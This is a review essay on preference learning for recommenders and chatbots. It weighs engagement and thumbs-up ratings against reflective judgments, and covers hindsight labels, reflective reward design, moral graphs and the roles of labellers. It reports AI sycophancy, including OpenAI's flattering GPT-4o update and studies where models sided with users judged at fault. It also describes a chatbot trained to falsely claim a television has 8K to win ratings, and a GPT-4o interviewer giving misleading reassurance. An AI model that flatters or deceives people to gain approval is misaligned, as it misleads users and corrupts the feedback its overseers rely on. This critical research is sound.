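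The researchers then simulated a third feed by taking each person's twenty or so tweets and keeping the ten she most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on her own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. It's therefore unlikely that people were mainly trying to look good, since anyone who wanted to seem fair-minded would have turned down those attacks too.

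Their answers don't necessarily express second-order preferences either. Someone can dislike attacks on her party and still reply furiously to each one. The algorithm shows her more attacks because she replies, but she never wanted to see them, so she has no desire for them that she wishes to lose. In her case, it is a mistake to treat engagement as a preference of any kind.

There is also some evidence that platforms can follow people's stated wishes without losing their attention. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of experts from seven major platforms, who agreed that using survey answers to rank posts can make people more likely to keep using a service. They also cite an experiment in which moving hostile political posts down the feed didn't reduce how much people liked and shared posts.

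### What a watched video can show

In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) argues that recommender systems frustrate people's second-order desires by design. He draws on Frankfurt's idea that people are true to themselves when they act on desires they endorse. Social media feeds rely mostly on clicks, likes, comments and viewing time, which he thinks provide little evidence of what people endorse.

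In his example, he scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. The system has only those twelve seconds as data, and it will probably show him more videos like the second. He may have enjoyed the video, or it may have caught his eye although he thinks such videos are a waste of time. He may have watched it because he hated it. Or he may have stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking to him, and not watched it at all.

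Brown is right that a single signal like this reveals very little, but only some of his explanations for it involve a second-order desire. If he was listening to his spouse, the system has counted an interruption as interest, and it could correct that error without any information about his ideals.

His conclusion that behavioural data can't reveal second-order preferences is also too strong. Khambatta and colleagues predicted strangers' ideal preferences from how likely they said they were to read or save other articles, without asking them about their ideals. They could do this because the answers of 898 other people had shown them how interest in one article relates to ideals about another. They used ratings, and ordinary clicks might work less well. Still, a company that asked some of its users what they endorse could make better guesses about the rest.

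Brown describes an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022), who let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Nobody was paid to set limits, but 78% set ones that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People who only wanted to look disciplined could have set limits too loose to matter, so these limits are better evidence of a real conflict than survey answers. Like booking the vegetarian restaurant, setting the limits doesn't show that people wanted to be rid of the desire itself. They also kept the other 84% of their screen time, which suggests that they didn't object to most of it.

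When choices and judgments differ, the choices are sometimes the better guide. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". If those suggestions came from what she had watched and played, her choices reflected something that her settled view of herself left out, so a survey of her ideals a year earlier would have missed it.

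Brown recognises that people can also learn false things about themselves this way. He imagines Farah, a Muslim woman who considers herself progressive and notices that her feed is full of posts for conservative women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and starts to avoid her relatives, but the system may have chosen the posts based on her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain their suggestions and prompt people to say what they would like to see, though he accepts that many users ignore the controls they already have.

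### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Chatbot developers also learn from quick reactions. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, much more flattering. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

The company's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), explains that OpenAI combines several reward signals in training. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Before the release, a test with a small number of users suggested that they liked the update, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly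 off". OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI doesn't report how many of the test users preferred the new version, how many people complained after the release, or how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. The episode therefore illustrates the problem but doesn't measure its size. The conflicting judgments also came from different people. The test users liked the model, while employees who had absorbed the company's written rules for its behavior had doubts. OpenAI's account doesn't show that anyone pressed thumbs-up and later regretted it.

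If some people did, new information is a likely reason. Suppose a woman shows ChatGPT her business plan and it calls the plan brilliant. She presses thumbs-up because she thinks this is an honest opinion. A week later it says the same about a plan she knows is bad, and she realises the praise meant nothing. She wanted an honest opinion on both days, so her thumbs-up came from a false belief, like the choice of the man who drank petrol. Another user might press thumbs-up because he enjoys the praise, even though he knows it is empty and wishes he didn't enjoy it.

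In a shorter account from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with the woman, who finds out within a week, but not with someone who never finds out. OpenAI still considers the buttons useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In most of those cases, such as when an answer is broken or off topic, people's quick reactions probably agree with their considered judgments.

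### How people rate a flatterer

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how common flattering advice is and then tested how it affects the people who receive it. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, all by writers the forum had judged to be at fault. In 51% of these cases, on average, 11 language models answered that the writer was not at fault. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one person who had hung rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular reply on Reddit was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

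The researchers then ran two randomised experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves as the writer of one of four such posts. They read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o, over eight rounds of conversation. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's actions either as justified or as unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower people's average ratings were with the flattering version than with the critical one:

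| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

A 9% difference in quality is about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effect is modest, but training a chatbot on such ratings would make it more agreeable.

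These results don't show a gap between people's choices and their own judgments, though they are often cited as evidence that people prefer what is bad for them. Participants rated the flattering version higher, trusted it more and wanted to use it again. They called it objective or fair about as often as the critical one. The people who disagreed with them were the researchers and, in the first experiment, Reddit's users.

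The flattery may also have affected the judgment needed to detect it. Someone convinced by a chatbot that she did nothing wrong will naturally think it gave her good advice. If a developer asks her afterward whether she endorses her high rating, she will probably say yes. She has no conflict between her desires and no sense of having made a mistake, because the same conversation produced both the rating and the belief that supports it.

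The design leaves some doubt about how much people like flattery itself. The critical version in the second experiment had instructions to treat people's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than honest advice would usually be. People may have marked it down for being unfair, and a balanced version might have scored as well as the flattering one. The researchers had also asked for conflicts that resembled ambiguous disputes, and nobody knows who was at fault in them, so some people may have had nothing to apologise for. Each person also saw only one version, so nobody chose between flattery and criticism.

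Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) have since published an expanded study in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. In it, even one interaction with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, close to the 50% in the earlier version. The study strengthens the evidence that flattery affects people, but it isn't an independent replication because the same team ran it.

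Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might like flattery less if they could see it, just as they stop trusting a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere. The second experiment came close to testing this. At the end, after collecting the ratings, the researchers told participants that they had assigned the model to agree or disagree with them, and that it hadn't really judged their behaviour. If they had then asked for the ratings again, people who lowered them would have shown that they had taken the agreement for an honest opinion. People who kept them high might still have found the advice useful, or might have wanted agreement all along. The researchers would have had to ask them directly to learn whether any of them wished they didn't want agreement.

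## Can a reward model learn from people's reflective judgments?

A developer could routinely collect the second ratings that Cheng and colleagues didn't ask for, and train on them. The simplest method is to collect the same preference labels later, once people know how the advice turned out. In other methods, people explain their labels, or compare values instead of answers. The most ambitious proposal would combine everything a person wants, including what she wants to want, into a single utility function. Even where a considered judgment deserves more authority than a quick click, a developer still has to collect it without distorting it.

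### Labels given after the outcome

Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, but the shop has none. She can't see the specifications, but the shop's chatbot can. If it tells her the truth, she leaves with nothing and gives the conversation a middling rating. If it says that one of the sets has 8K, she buys that set and gives a high rating before discovering the error at home.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that rating advice involves a forecast, because the value of advice depends on what happens when somebody acts on it. They compare two averages of a user's utility, which is the reward she gets from what she does after the conversation. The foresight value averages over the states of the world she considers possible after talking to the chatbot. The hindsight value averages over the states predicted by a separate world model that doesn't see the conversation.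 A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making her too optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight value only by influencing what she does next.

Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes because waiting for real ones would take time, and bad advice would harm some people in the meantime. A language model plays a shopper who talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. The world model then predicts whether the purchase meets her requirement, and the simulated shopper picks the better of two conversations only after learning the result. The researchers use these choices as ordinary preference labels in training. They collected 10,000 labels each for advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the main experiments, the same language model played the shopper and predicted the outcomes, so no human supplied a training label.

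The researchers tested the shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and consulted one of two versions of a small chatbot. One version was trained on labels given before the outcome and the other on labels given after it. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying something unsuitable had a utility of −1. For a suitable purchase, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product cost $500 would score 0.5.

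| Measure | Trained on immediate labels | Trained on hindsight labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two versions almost the same, so the ratings that chat products usually collect would not have shown that one was misleading them. Users of that version would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. The study probably overstates how much hindsight would help in an ordinary shop, because participants had a single clear requirement and no other way to check what the chatbot told them.

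The delay replaces the shopper's false belief about the television with a true one, but she wants 8K resolution both times. Hindsight labels could therefore help when labellers are misinformed, provided the outcome eventually corrects them. But the labels don't record whether the shopper wishes she cared less about televisions.

Mistakes in the world model can also mislead training. If the world model wrongly predicts that one brand of television will last twenty years, a chatbot that steers people towards that brand will get good labels. Liang and colleagues point out, however, that these mistakes don't reward the chatbot for deceiving anyone, because they don't depend on what it tells the user.

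Real hindsight has its own bias. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a position paper on how AI systems influence preferences, review experiments in which people who chose between options came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happened most often when their original preferences were weak. A shopper with no firm opinion about two suitable televisions may therefore end up liking whichever one they bought on the chatbot's recommendation.

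### Labels with explanations

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, build a separate reward model for each person out of a conversation. In their first study, 21 people watched clips of a small farming game. Four agents each own an orchard on a grid, and one of them, coloured blue, collects apples and sometimes wanders into the others' orchards. Each participant had to work out what would count as respectful behaviour by the blue agent, with help from a system that works as follows:

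1. The system shows a few clips that differ from each other as much as possible. The person explains in one to three sentences whether the agent is respectful in each.
2. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It also suggests others, such as whether the agent picks up garbage. The person responds to both and can go back and revise the explanations.
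3. The language model reads the conversation and estimates how likely this person is to call the agent respectful in some further clips. It asks about the clip where "respectful" and "disrespectful" are closest to equally likely.
4. The finished reward model is the language model with the whole conversation in its prompt. It gives a new clip a reward of 1 if "respectful" is the more likely answer, and 0 otherwise.

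This method doesn't require pooling labels from different people, which is useful when they mean different things by the same word. Participants used 12 features in total to judge respect. One person looked only at whether the agent stayed in its orchard, three people used seven features each, and only one pair used exactly the same set.

In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should endanger in an unavoidable accident. After the dialogue, participants in both studies labelled 50 scenarios. The researchers used 20 of these labels to test the reward models, and the other 30 to train small neural networks for comparison:

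| Method | Respect (21 people) | Driving dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Dialogue without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on the person's own 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect are the average of the accuracy on respectful clips and the accuracy on disrespectful clips, so guessing would score 50%. Reflection raised accuracy by 9 percentage points in the first study (p = 0.002) and by 12 in the second (p = 0.05).

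In the driving study, however, plain labels did much better than the dialogue and were quicker to collect. Participants took about 18 minutes to complete the dialogue and 12 minutes to label all 50 scenarios, though the network needed only 30 of those labels. The dialogue was more useful for respect, where participants agreed with each other less. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an old language model, so a current one might predict people's labels better from the same conversations, with or without the reflection.

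### Comparing values instead of answers

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) ask people to compare values. They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing, excluding anything she attends to only as a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Only the second consideration reflects a value, because she cares about intimacy for its own sake.

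In their trial, 500 Americans each chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. The imagined users were a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the 6 January rioters used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about what a chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, when the person had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. It then summarised the answers on a card, which the participant could edit. Under the card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, a chatbot should look for signs of genuine curiosity in the user and for chances to guide them towards their passions.

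GPT-4 also wrote stories about people who moved from the value on one card to the value on another. In one, the narrator used to instil discipline, realises that the aim was always a sense of achievement, and decides that curiosity is a better way to reach it. Participants were asked whether the person in the story had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. Each arrow applies only in one kind of situation, such as advising someone in distress. Klingefjord and colleagues call the resulting network a moral graph.

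Klingefjord and colleagues find the best value for a situation using PageRank, an algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values that score highly. Suppose ten people say that curiosity is wiser than discipline, and three people say that patience is wiser than curiosity. Counting votes would put curiosity first, with ten votes to three for patience. With its usual settings, PageRank gives discipline about 0.18, curiosity 0.34 and patience 0.47, because support for curiosity also counts towards patience. That is reasonable if the ten people would also have preferred patience to curiosity, but nobody asked them to compare the two. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption needs more testing.

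The trial produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows, and participants typically took 15 minutes. They saw where their value had ended up, next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. There was also some evidence that the graph can pick out relevant experience. Among 60 participants who had considered or had an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", though only 22% named it. As the researchers counted more votes, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under direct voting. However, one rising value is weak evidence that the method finds expertise in general.

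Developers could use the graph in training much as they use preference labels. For each chatbot answer, a developer would identify the kind of situation, look up the highest-scoring value for it, and have a person or a language model rate how well the answer follows that value's card. Those ratings would serve as rewards. Klingefjord and colleagues left this step for future work and said they had begun to fine-tune a model on a new, larger graph.

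### Combining preferences and meta-preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal what an irrational person wants, has also proposed a way to build one utility function from a person's contradictory preferences. He calls second-order preferences meta-preferences. According to Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI system would do most of the work of inferring what she wants, but people would have to supply the right assumptions, definitions and rules for combining preferences. The procedure is roughly this:

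1. Collect the judgments in the person's own mental models, such as that one outcome would be better than another or that an action was a mistake. Keep only judgments that she makes, or would make, in reasonable situations. A wish for sushi on passing a restaurant counts, but a wish induced by drugs or brain surgery doesn't.
2. Weight each preference by its intensity.
3. Use her meta-preferences to raise the weight of preferences she endorses and lower the weight of those she rejects.
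4. Add up most of the weighted preferences. Combine preferences about what kind of person to be with a smooth minimum, a function that depends mainly on whichever preference is least satisfied.
5. If she has strong meta-preferences about the method itself, change the method to suit them.

The result can depend heavily on the rule in the fourth step. Suppose a woman wants to be a good musician and a good mother, and cares equally about both. One plan for her year scores 10 for music and 1 for motherhood, and another scores 4 for each. If we add the scores, the first plan wins by 11 to 8. A common form of the smooth minimum is

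−ln(e^−x + e^−y),

where x and y are the two scores. It gives the first plan about 1.0 and the second about 3.3, so the second wins.

The order of the steps can also matter. Suppose the man who wants an expensive watch, and wishes he could lose his scruple about vanity, gives his desire for the watch a weight of 3 and his desire to save the money a weight of 2. His scruple halves the weight of any vain desire, and his impatience with the scruple reduces the scruple's weight to zero. If the scruple takes effect first, the desire for the watch falls to 1.5 and he saves the money. If the impatience takes effect first, the scruple does nothing and he buys the watch. Starting with the highest-order preference would settle the order, but it would give that preference an authority it may not deserve.

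*Synthesising divergent preferences* describes someone who hasn't thought hard about population ethics (how many people there should be and how well off). He has a vague preference for total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the most total well-being, but also some egalitarian preferences. He also has many judgments about particular cases from history, books and films, and a meta-preference for simple models. If that meta-preference is strong, it could override most of his particular judgments. According to the post, a synthesis that is too simple could lose most of human value, while one that isn't simple enough would be only slightly inefficient. A great deal could therefore depend on how strongly he prefers simple models, which he has probably never considered.

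Armstrong accepts some arbitrary choices because he is aiming for an adequate result rather than the best one. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple imaginary agent and suggests that there may be a cleaner way to combine preferences than the one in his research agenda. An earlier post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, treats conflicts between different people as easier to resolve than conflicts within one person. Armstrong also suspects that people might object to any synthesis an AI system showed them, because they are often contrarian. In that case, someone might reject a utility function on reflection even though it was built partly from her own reflective judgments.

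### Clearer values or new ones?

The dialogue may have clarified what Blair and colleagues' participants already meant by respect, or the system may have given them a new idea of it. We can't tell which from the accuracy figures, because participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue. In interviews, some said the system's suggestions had led them to revise their definitions.

The comparison may also have favoured reflection. An earlier version of the study, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), reports the same result for respect and explains that the method without reflection used only what the same people had written before the reflective step. If someone decided during the dialogue that picking up garbage mattered, her earlier explanations would be a poor guide to her later labels. The method with reflection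 would then look better even if the dialogue had replaced her view rather than clarified it. The 2025 paper suggests that the comparison also included examples people explained later, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

Some evidence suggests that the dialogue did more than change people's minds. Seven of the 21 participants in the respect study revised their explanations, compared with one of the nine in the driving study. If the dialogue had helped only by changing people's minds, it should have helped less in the driving study, but the measured gain there was slightly larger. However, nine people are too few to settle the question. The reflective version also included an extra question, so it may have predicted better simply because it had more information.

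People may be right to adopt a new value during the dialogue, such as caring about garbage once the system mentions it. The problem for a developer is that a different suggestion might have produced a different value. To test this, researchers could have people label the same scenarios before and after the dialogue, and give two groups different lists of suggestions. If both groups ended up with similar definitions, the suggestions probably helped people notice something they already cared about. If each group adopted whatever was on its list, the reward model would have learned the interviewer's ideas.

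Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants gained a better idea of what mattered to them, but this has the same two explanations, because a person who has just adopted a value will probably also feel that she understands herself better.

### How the questioner steers

A transcript from the moral graph trial shows how an interviewer can get a person to agree to something they don't believe. The participant began by writing that the girl would be committing murder. After several questions, GPT-4 produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for Christians, because she thought it was wrong to encourage anyone to follow a false religion. GPT-4 replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users, and asked whether she was satisfied. She said no. It asked again,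 only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript shows no change to the card.

The reassurance was also misleading, because the graph is meant to guide how a model answers everybody. One bad interview doesn't show how often this happened. The researchers found that 97% of participants arrived at a card, but this case shows why that doesn't mean the cards were accurate.

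The stories about wisdom carry a greater risk, because GPT-4 chose which changes of value to write about and the researchers instructed it to make each one look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A participant who agrees that the narrator has become wiser may be responding to how well the story is written. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is open to bias from the language model and that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people.

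The researchers found only one small cycle in the graph, in which arrows led from a value through others back to itself. Having so few cycles would be good evidence of consistent judgment if participants had read equally persuasive stories in both directions. But if GPT-4 mostly wrote stories that went from discipline to curiosity and hardly any that went the other way, there would be few cycles whatever people thought. The researchers could test this by writing the reverse of every story and showing it to different people. If most people accepted one direction and rejected the other, that arrow would deserve some trust.

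Hindsight labels can be steered too, because somebody decides which outcomes to reveal. A shopper who learns that her new television has 8K, but not that a suitable one cost half as much, will give a good rating to a chatbot that hid the cheaper set. In Armstrong's procedure, deciding which situations count as reasonable has a similar effect. He wants to keep the AI system from influencing that decision, but then its designers have to make it.

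### Answers that sound good

People who are asked about respect or wisdom may give the answer they think a good person would give. Klingefjord and colleagues try to avoid this by asking about particular times when someone made a choice based on that value. Making up a detailed story is harder than repeating a slogan, and the woman who began with "murder" went on to say that she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. But the interviewer can't check such stories, and participants lose nothing by claiming to be more patient with their children than they are.

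The high approval ratings for the trial have the same weakness. Participants had spent 15 minutes with a polite interviewer that praised their answers, and may have been polite in return. The process got higher ratings than a comparison study in which people voted on each other's short statements about how a chatbot should behave. But that study had no friendly interviewer, so we can't tell whether the higher ratings reflect satisfaction or politeness.

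A developer could test people's reflective judgments by asking them to act on them. A father who says that curiosity is wiser than discipline could choose which of two chatbots his own son will use for homework. If he picks the strict one, he may have misdescribed his values, or he may sincerely hold them but be too tired to live by them, as Mill thought people often are. Liang and colleagues used a simpler test, in which shoppers decided whether to return what they had bought. It worked because the researchers had given the shoppers a requirement and knew whether the product met it. No one assigned the father his values, so the developer has nothing comparable to check his choice against.

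### When the system changes what people want

Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems help to form the preferences they are supposed to learn. A recommender, for example, can turn a casual listener into a devoted fan over a weekend. They write that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". They say developers should govern how systems change preferences rather than treat preferences as a fixed target. They want the changes to be endorsed by people on reflection, based on sound information and free from manipulation. The paper offers a framework and a review of earlier research, but no experiment showing that a developer could apply these standards.

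Hindsight labels protect people against false expectations, but not against a change in what they want. Liang and colleagues' definition of utility takes the user's preferences as given. Suppose a student who loves difficult subjects asks a chatbot which courses to take. Over several weeks, it persuades her that high marks matter more than interest. She takes easy courses, gets high marks and gives the advice a good rating at the end of the year. She isn't mistaken about the courses, but her earlier self would have rated the same year badly, and the label records only the later judgment.

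Reflective dialogue could make the problem worse if developers trained the interviewer to improve the reward model's accuracy, which Blair and colleagues didn't do. The interviewer could raise accuracy on a person's later labels by learning what she means by respect, or by talking her into a definition that is easy to predict, such as staying in one's own orchard. A moral graph could have a similar effect over time. If millions of people took advice from a chatbot trained on the graph, their next interviews would probably contain some of its values, so a rise in agreement could be due to the chatbot.

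A developer can detect some of this influence by recording what people want before they use the system, and by comparing them with people who don't use it. This can show that the system changed what people want, but not whether the change was good. A tutor who teaches a child to enjoy mathematics also changes what the child wants. People's endorsement of the change is weak evidence that it was good if the system also influenced the standards they use to judge it.

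### Evidence from models in use

None of the work described here has yet shown that any of the four methods improves a deployed model. Liang and colleagues come closest because they trained language models and tested them on people, but their models were small and participants received replies generated in advance. After training on shopping alone, their hindsight model also hallucinated less on a standard set of tests. Its average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while the model trained on immediate labels scored 0.43.

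Blair and colleagues measured how well their reward models predicted labels, and left language models for future work. Klingefjord and colleagues built a target for training but had not yet reported how training on it changes a model's answers. Armstrong's procedure has been tried only on imaginary cases. The news recommender that used people's ideal preferences did leave its users feeling better off, but the experiment used ten articles.

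A company could test any of the first three methods by training two versions of its chatbot, one on quick labels and one on reflective judgments, and assigning users to them at random. Measuring satisfaction would not be enough, because users in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were satisfied with flattering chatbots. The company could check whether people's purchases and plans worked out, and ask them months later what they thought of the advice. It could also show the conversations to people who had used neither version, since neither chatbot would have shaped their standards.

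## What should a preference label be taken to stand for?

A company will sometimes disagree with the people who supplied its labels, whether it collects quick labels or reflective judgments. Whether it may overrule them depends on what it wanted from them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles labellers might have. They might extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They might supply evidence about some fact, including what other people think. Or they might have authority, so that their verdicts give the company a reason to act even if it thinks they are wrong.

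Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the words of a popular song whose chorus contains a racial slur. One answer prints the slur, and the other replaces it with asterisks. A hundred people compare the answers, and 60 pick the asterisks. The company's own policy is to quote published lyrics in full. Applied to this case, Coyne's distinctions work out roughly as follows:

| What the labeller does | Whom to ask | What the 60–40 split means | How to find errors |
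|---|---|---|---|
| Extends the designers' judgment | People who tend to agree with the designers | Sixty people got the policy wrong | Compare with the designers' own answers |
| Supplies evidence about a fact, such as whether the printed slur hurts readers | People likely to know, such as readers the slur targets | Some people are mistaken, probably the minority | See whether labellers agree, or check what happens to readers |
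| Supplies evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of what others think | Opinion is divided about 60–40 | Compare with a larger survey |
| Has authority to decide | A random or representative panel | The asterisks win, if the majority rules | Check that the company chose the panel fairly |

The company would train its reward model differently in each case. If labellers extend its policy, the company should mark the full lyric as better and discard the 60 contrary clicks. If they are a sample of public opinion, it should keep the 60% share, which the Bradley–Terry model converts to a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, in favour of the version with asterisks. If they have authority and the majority rules, it should mark the version with asterisks as better.

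For questions of fact, Coyne appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows how a majority can be more reliable than its members. If each labeller is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, as might happen on a question about goldfish memory because of a common misconception, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. A company therefore needs a reason other than majority agreement to think that its labellers know the subject.

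A company that learns from a survey that 60% of people object to the slur still has to decide whether that is enough to remove it, because the survey is only evidence. If a panel has authority, its vote settles the matter. Coyne doesn't think a lone contractor could have this authority, but he thinks a representative group might, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if the company has agreed to be bound by it. It isn't obvious which population the group should represent when people use the same chatbot in many countries, since a panel of Americans would have little claim to decide what Nigerians may read.

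### What developers have asked for

Few developers have explained which role their labellers play. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because its researchers screened applicants partly by how well they agreed with the researchers' own rankings, and answered labellers' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. He reads an early Anthropic paper on RLHF as gathering evidence because its researchers mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

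The instructions for InstructGPT's labellers called for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but did not make clear by whose standard. Some labellers may have answered as they thought OpenAI would, others for themselves, and others on behalf of the public. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain why labellers often disagree. He also thinks it was inconsistent for the researchers to ask applicants how well they could recognise speech that is sensitive for different groups, since this treats labellers as a source of evidence. That criticism seems too harsh, because designers may want their model to respect those groups' sense of what is offensive, and people who know what the groups find offensive are best able to carry out that wish. Coyne himself allows for designers who prefer to follow the community's judgment.

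A more serious problem arises when a company describes one role in public and uses another. If it drops every labeller who disagrees with its designers and then announces that the public chose how its chatbot behaves, the public seems to share the blame for the designers' decisions. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering".

He recommends collecting separate labels for each quality and giving the labels a role that suits it. The company can decide matters of style, because no tone is objectively correct and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. Judging offensiveness requires evidence about community standards, while judging drug doses requires evidence about the facts. He points out that designers know no more about doses than ordinary labellers, who know little, so the company should ask pharmacists.

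For political controversies he favours authority. His example is whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 American presidential election or decline to answer. A panel could reasonably have authority over whether the chatbot answers, but because it can't make a false answer true, the content of any answer remains a question of evidence.

### Harmful, malicious and adaptive preferences

Preferences may be the wrong target even if a company collects them properly. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, grants that inferring preferences from behaviour is useful because it relies on data an AI system can observe and can guide the system in real time when nobody is giving instructions. But people rarely face emergencies, so their ordinary behaviour is a poor guide to what they would want in one.

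Gabriel's main objection is that there is no clear reason to give these preferences authority over what an AI system does. People choose things that harm them because they are misinformed or addicted, or because they care too little about the future. They also have preferences about how others should live, including other people's private sexual behaviour, and some people want others to suffer. People who have had few opportunities may learn to want little, like the girl who was glad she had stopped wishing to study.

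Better information would correct only some of this. Gabriel considers aligning AI with what people would want if they were informed and rational, but he agrees with David Hume that an informed person who reasons soundly could still have any aim. For example, a bully who knows exactly how much he hurts his victim may enjoy it more. Gabriel prefers to align AI with principles, and thinks the central task is to find a fair way for people with different moral beliefs to choose them. One such principle is Mill's, that people should be free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. An AI system that followed this principle would still satisfy most preferences.

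These objections apply most directly to systems that learn from users' own behaviour. A gambler who keeps asking a chatbot for betting tips reveals a preference that may ruin him. A paid labeller who compares two answers to the gambler's question isn't satisfying a craving of her own, and she may well pick the one that suggests he stop.

### Reasons behind the preference

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a ranking of two options omits those reasons. Suppose two labellers both pick the asterisks, one because the slur hurts people and the other because he dislikes bad language. Their labels match, but they would probably disagree about a lyric with an ordinary swear word, or about a historian's question on where the slur came from. A reward model that doesn't represent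 their reasons may generalise in a way neither would endorse.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options under several concepts, such as honesty or beauty, weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, and then decides. The weighing may fail. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better, without finding them equally good, but a reward model would still give each option a number.

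They conclude that learning a single reward suits only narrow tasks, in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. Other systems should follow standards suited to their social role, which everyone with a stake in them should negotiate. The student in the earlier example wants a complete solution to her homework on Monday, but on Sunday she wished she didn't. A developer who aims at her preferences has to decide which one to follow. A developer building a tutor can ask what a good tutor would do, which is probably to give a hint. An answer key should give the solution.

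This works best for roles that people already understand. Pharmacists and teachers have professional rules and long experience to draw on, but nobody has decades of experience with general-purpose chatbots. People may well disagree about whether a good assistant volunteers criticism or waits to be asked, and they would have to compare proposals to settle it. The developer would still need labellers to judge which of two answers better meets the agreed standard. They would answer a narrower question, such as which reply a good tutor would give, and their labels would be evidence about the standard instead of a record of what they like.

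### Richer descriptions of values

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the institutions around AI. A recommender system registers a user's desire for connection as engagement, the company counts that engagement as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Preference data can't prevent this loss of information about what the user values, because the data mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure.

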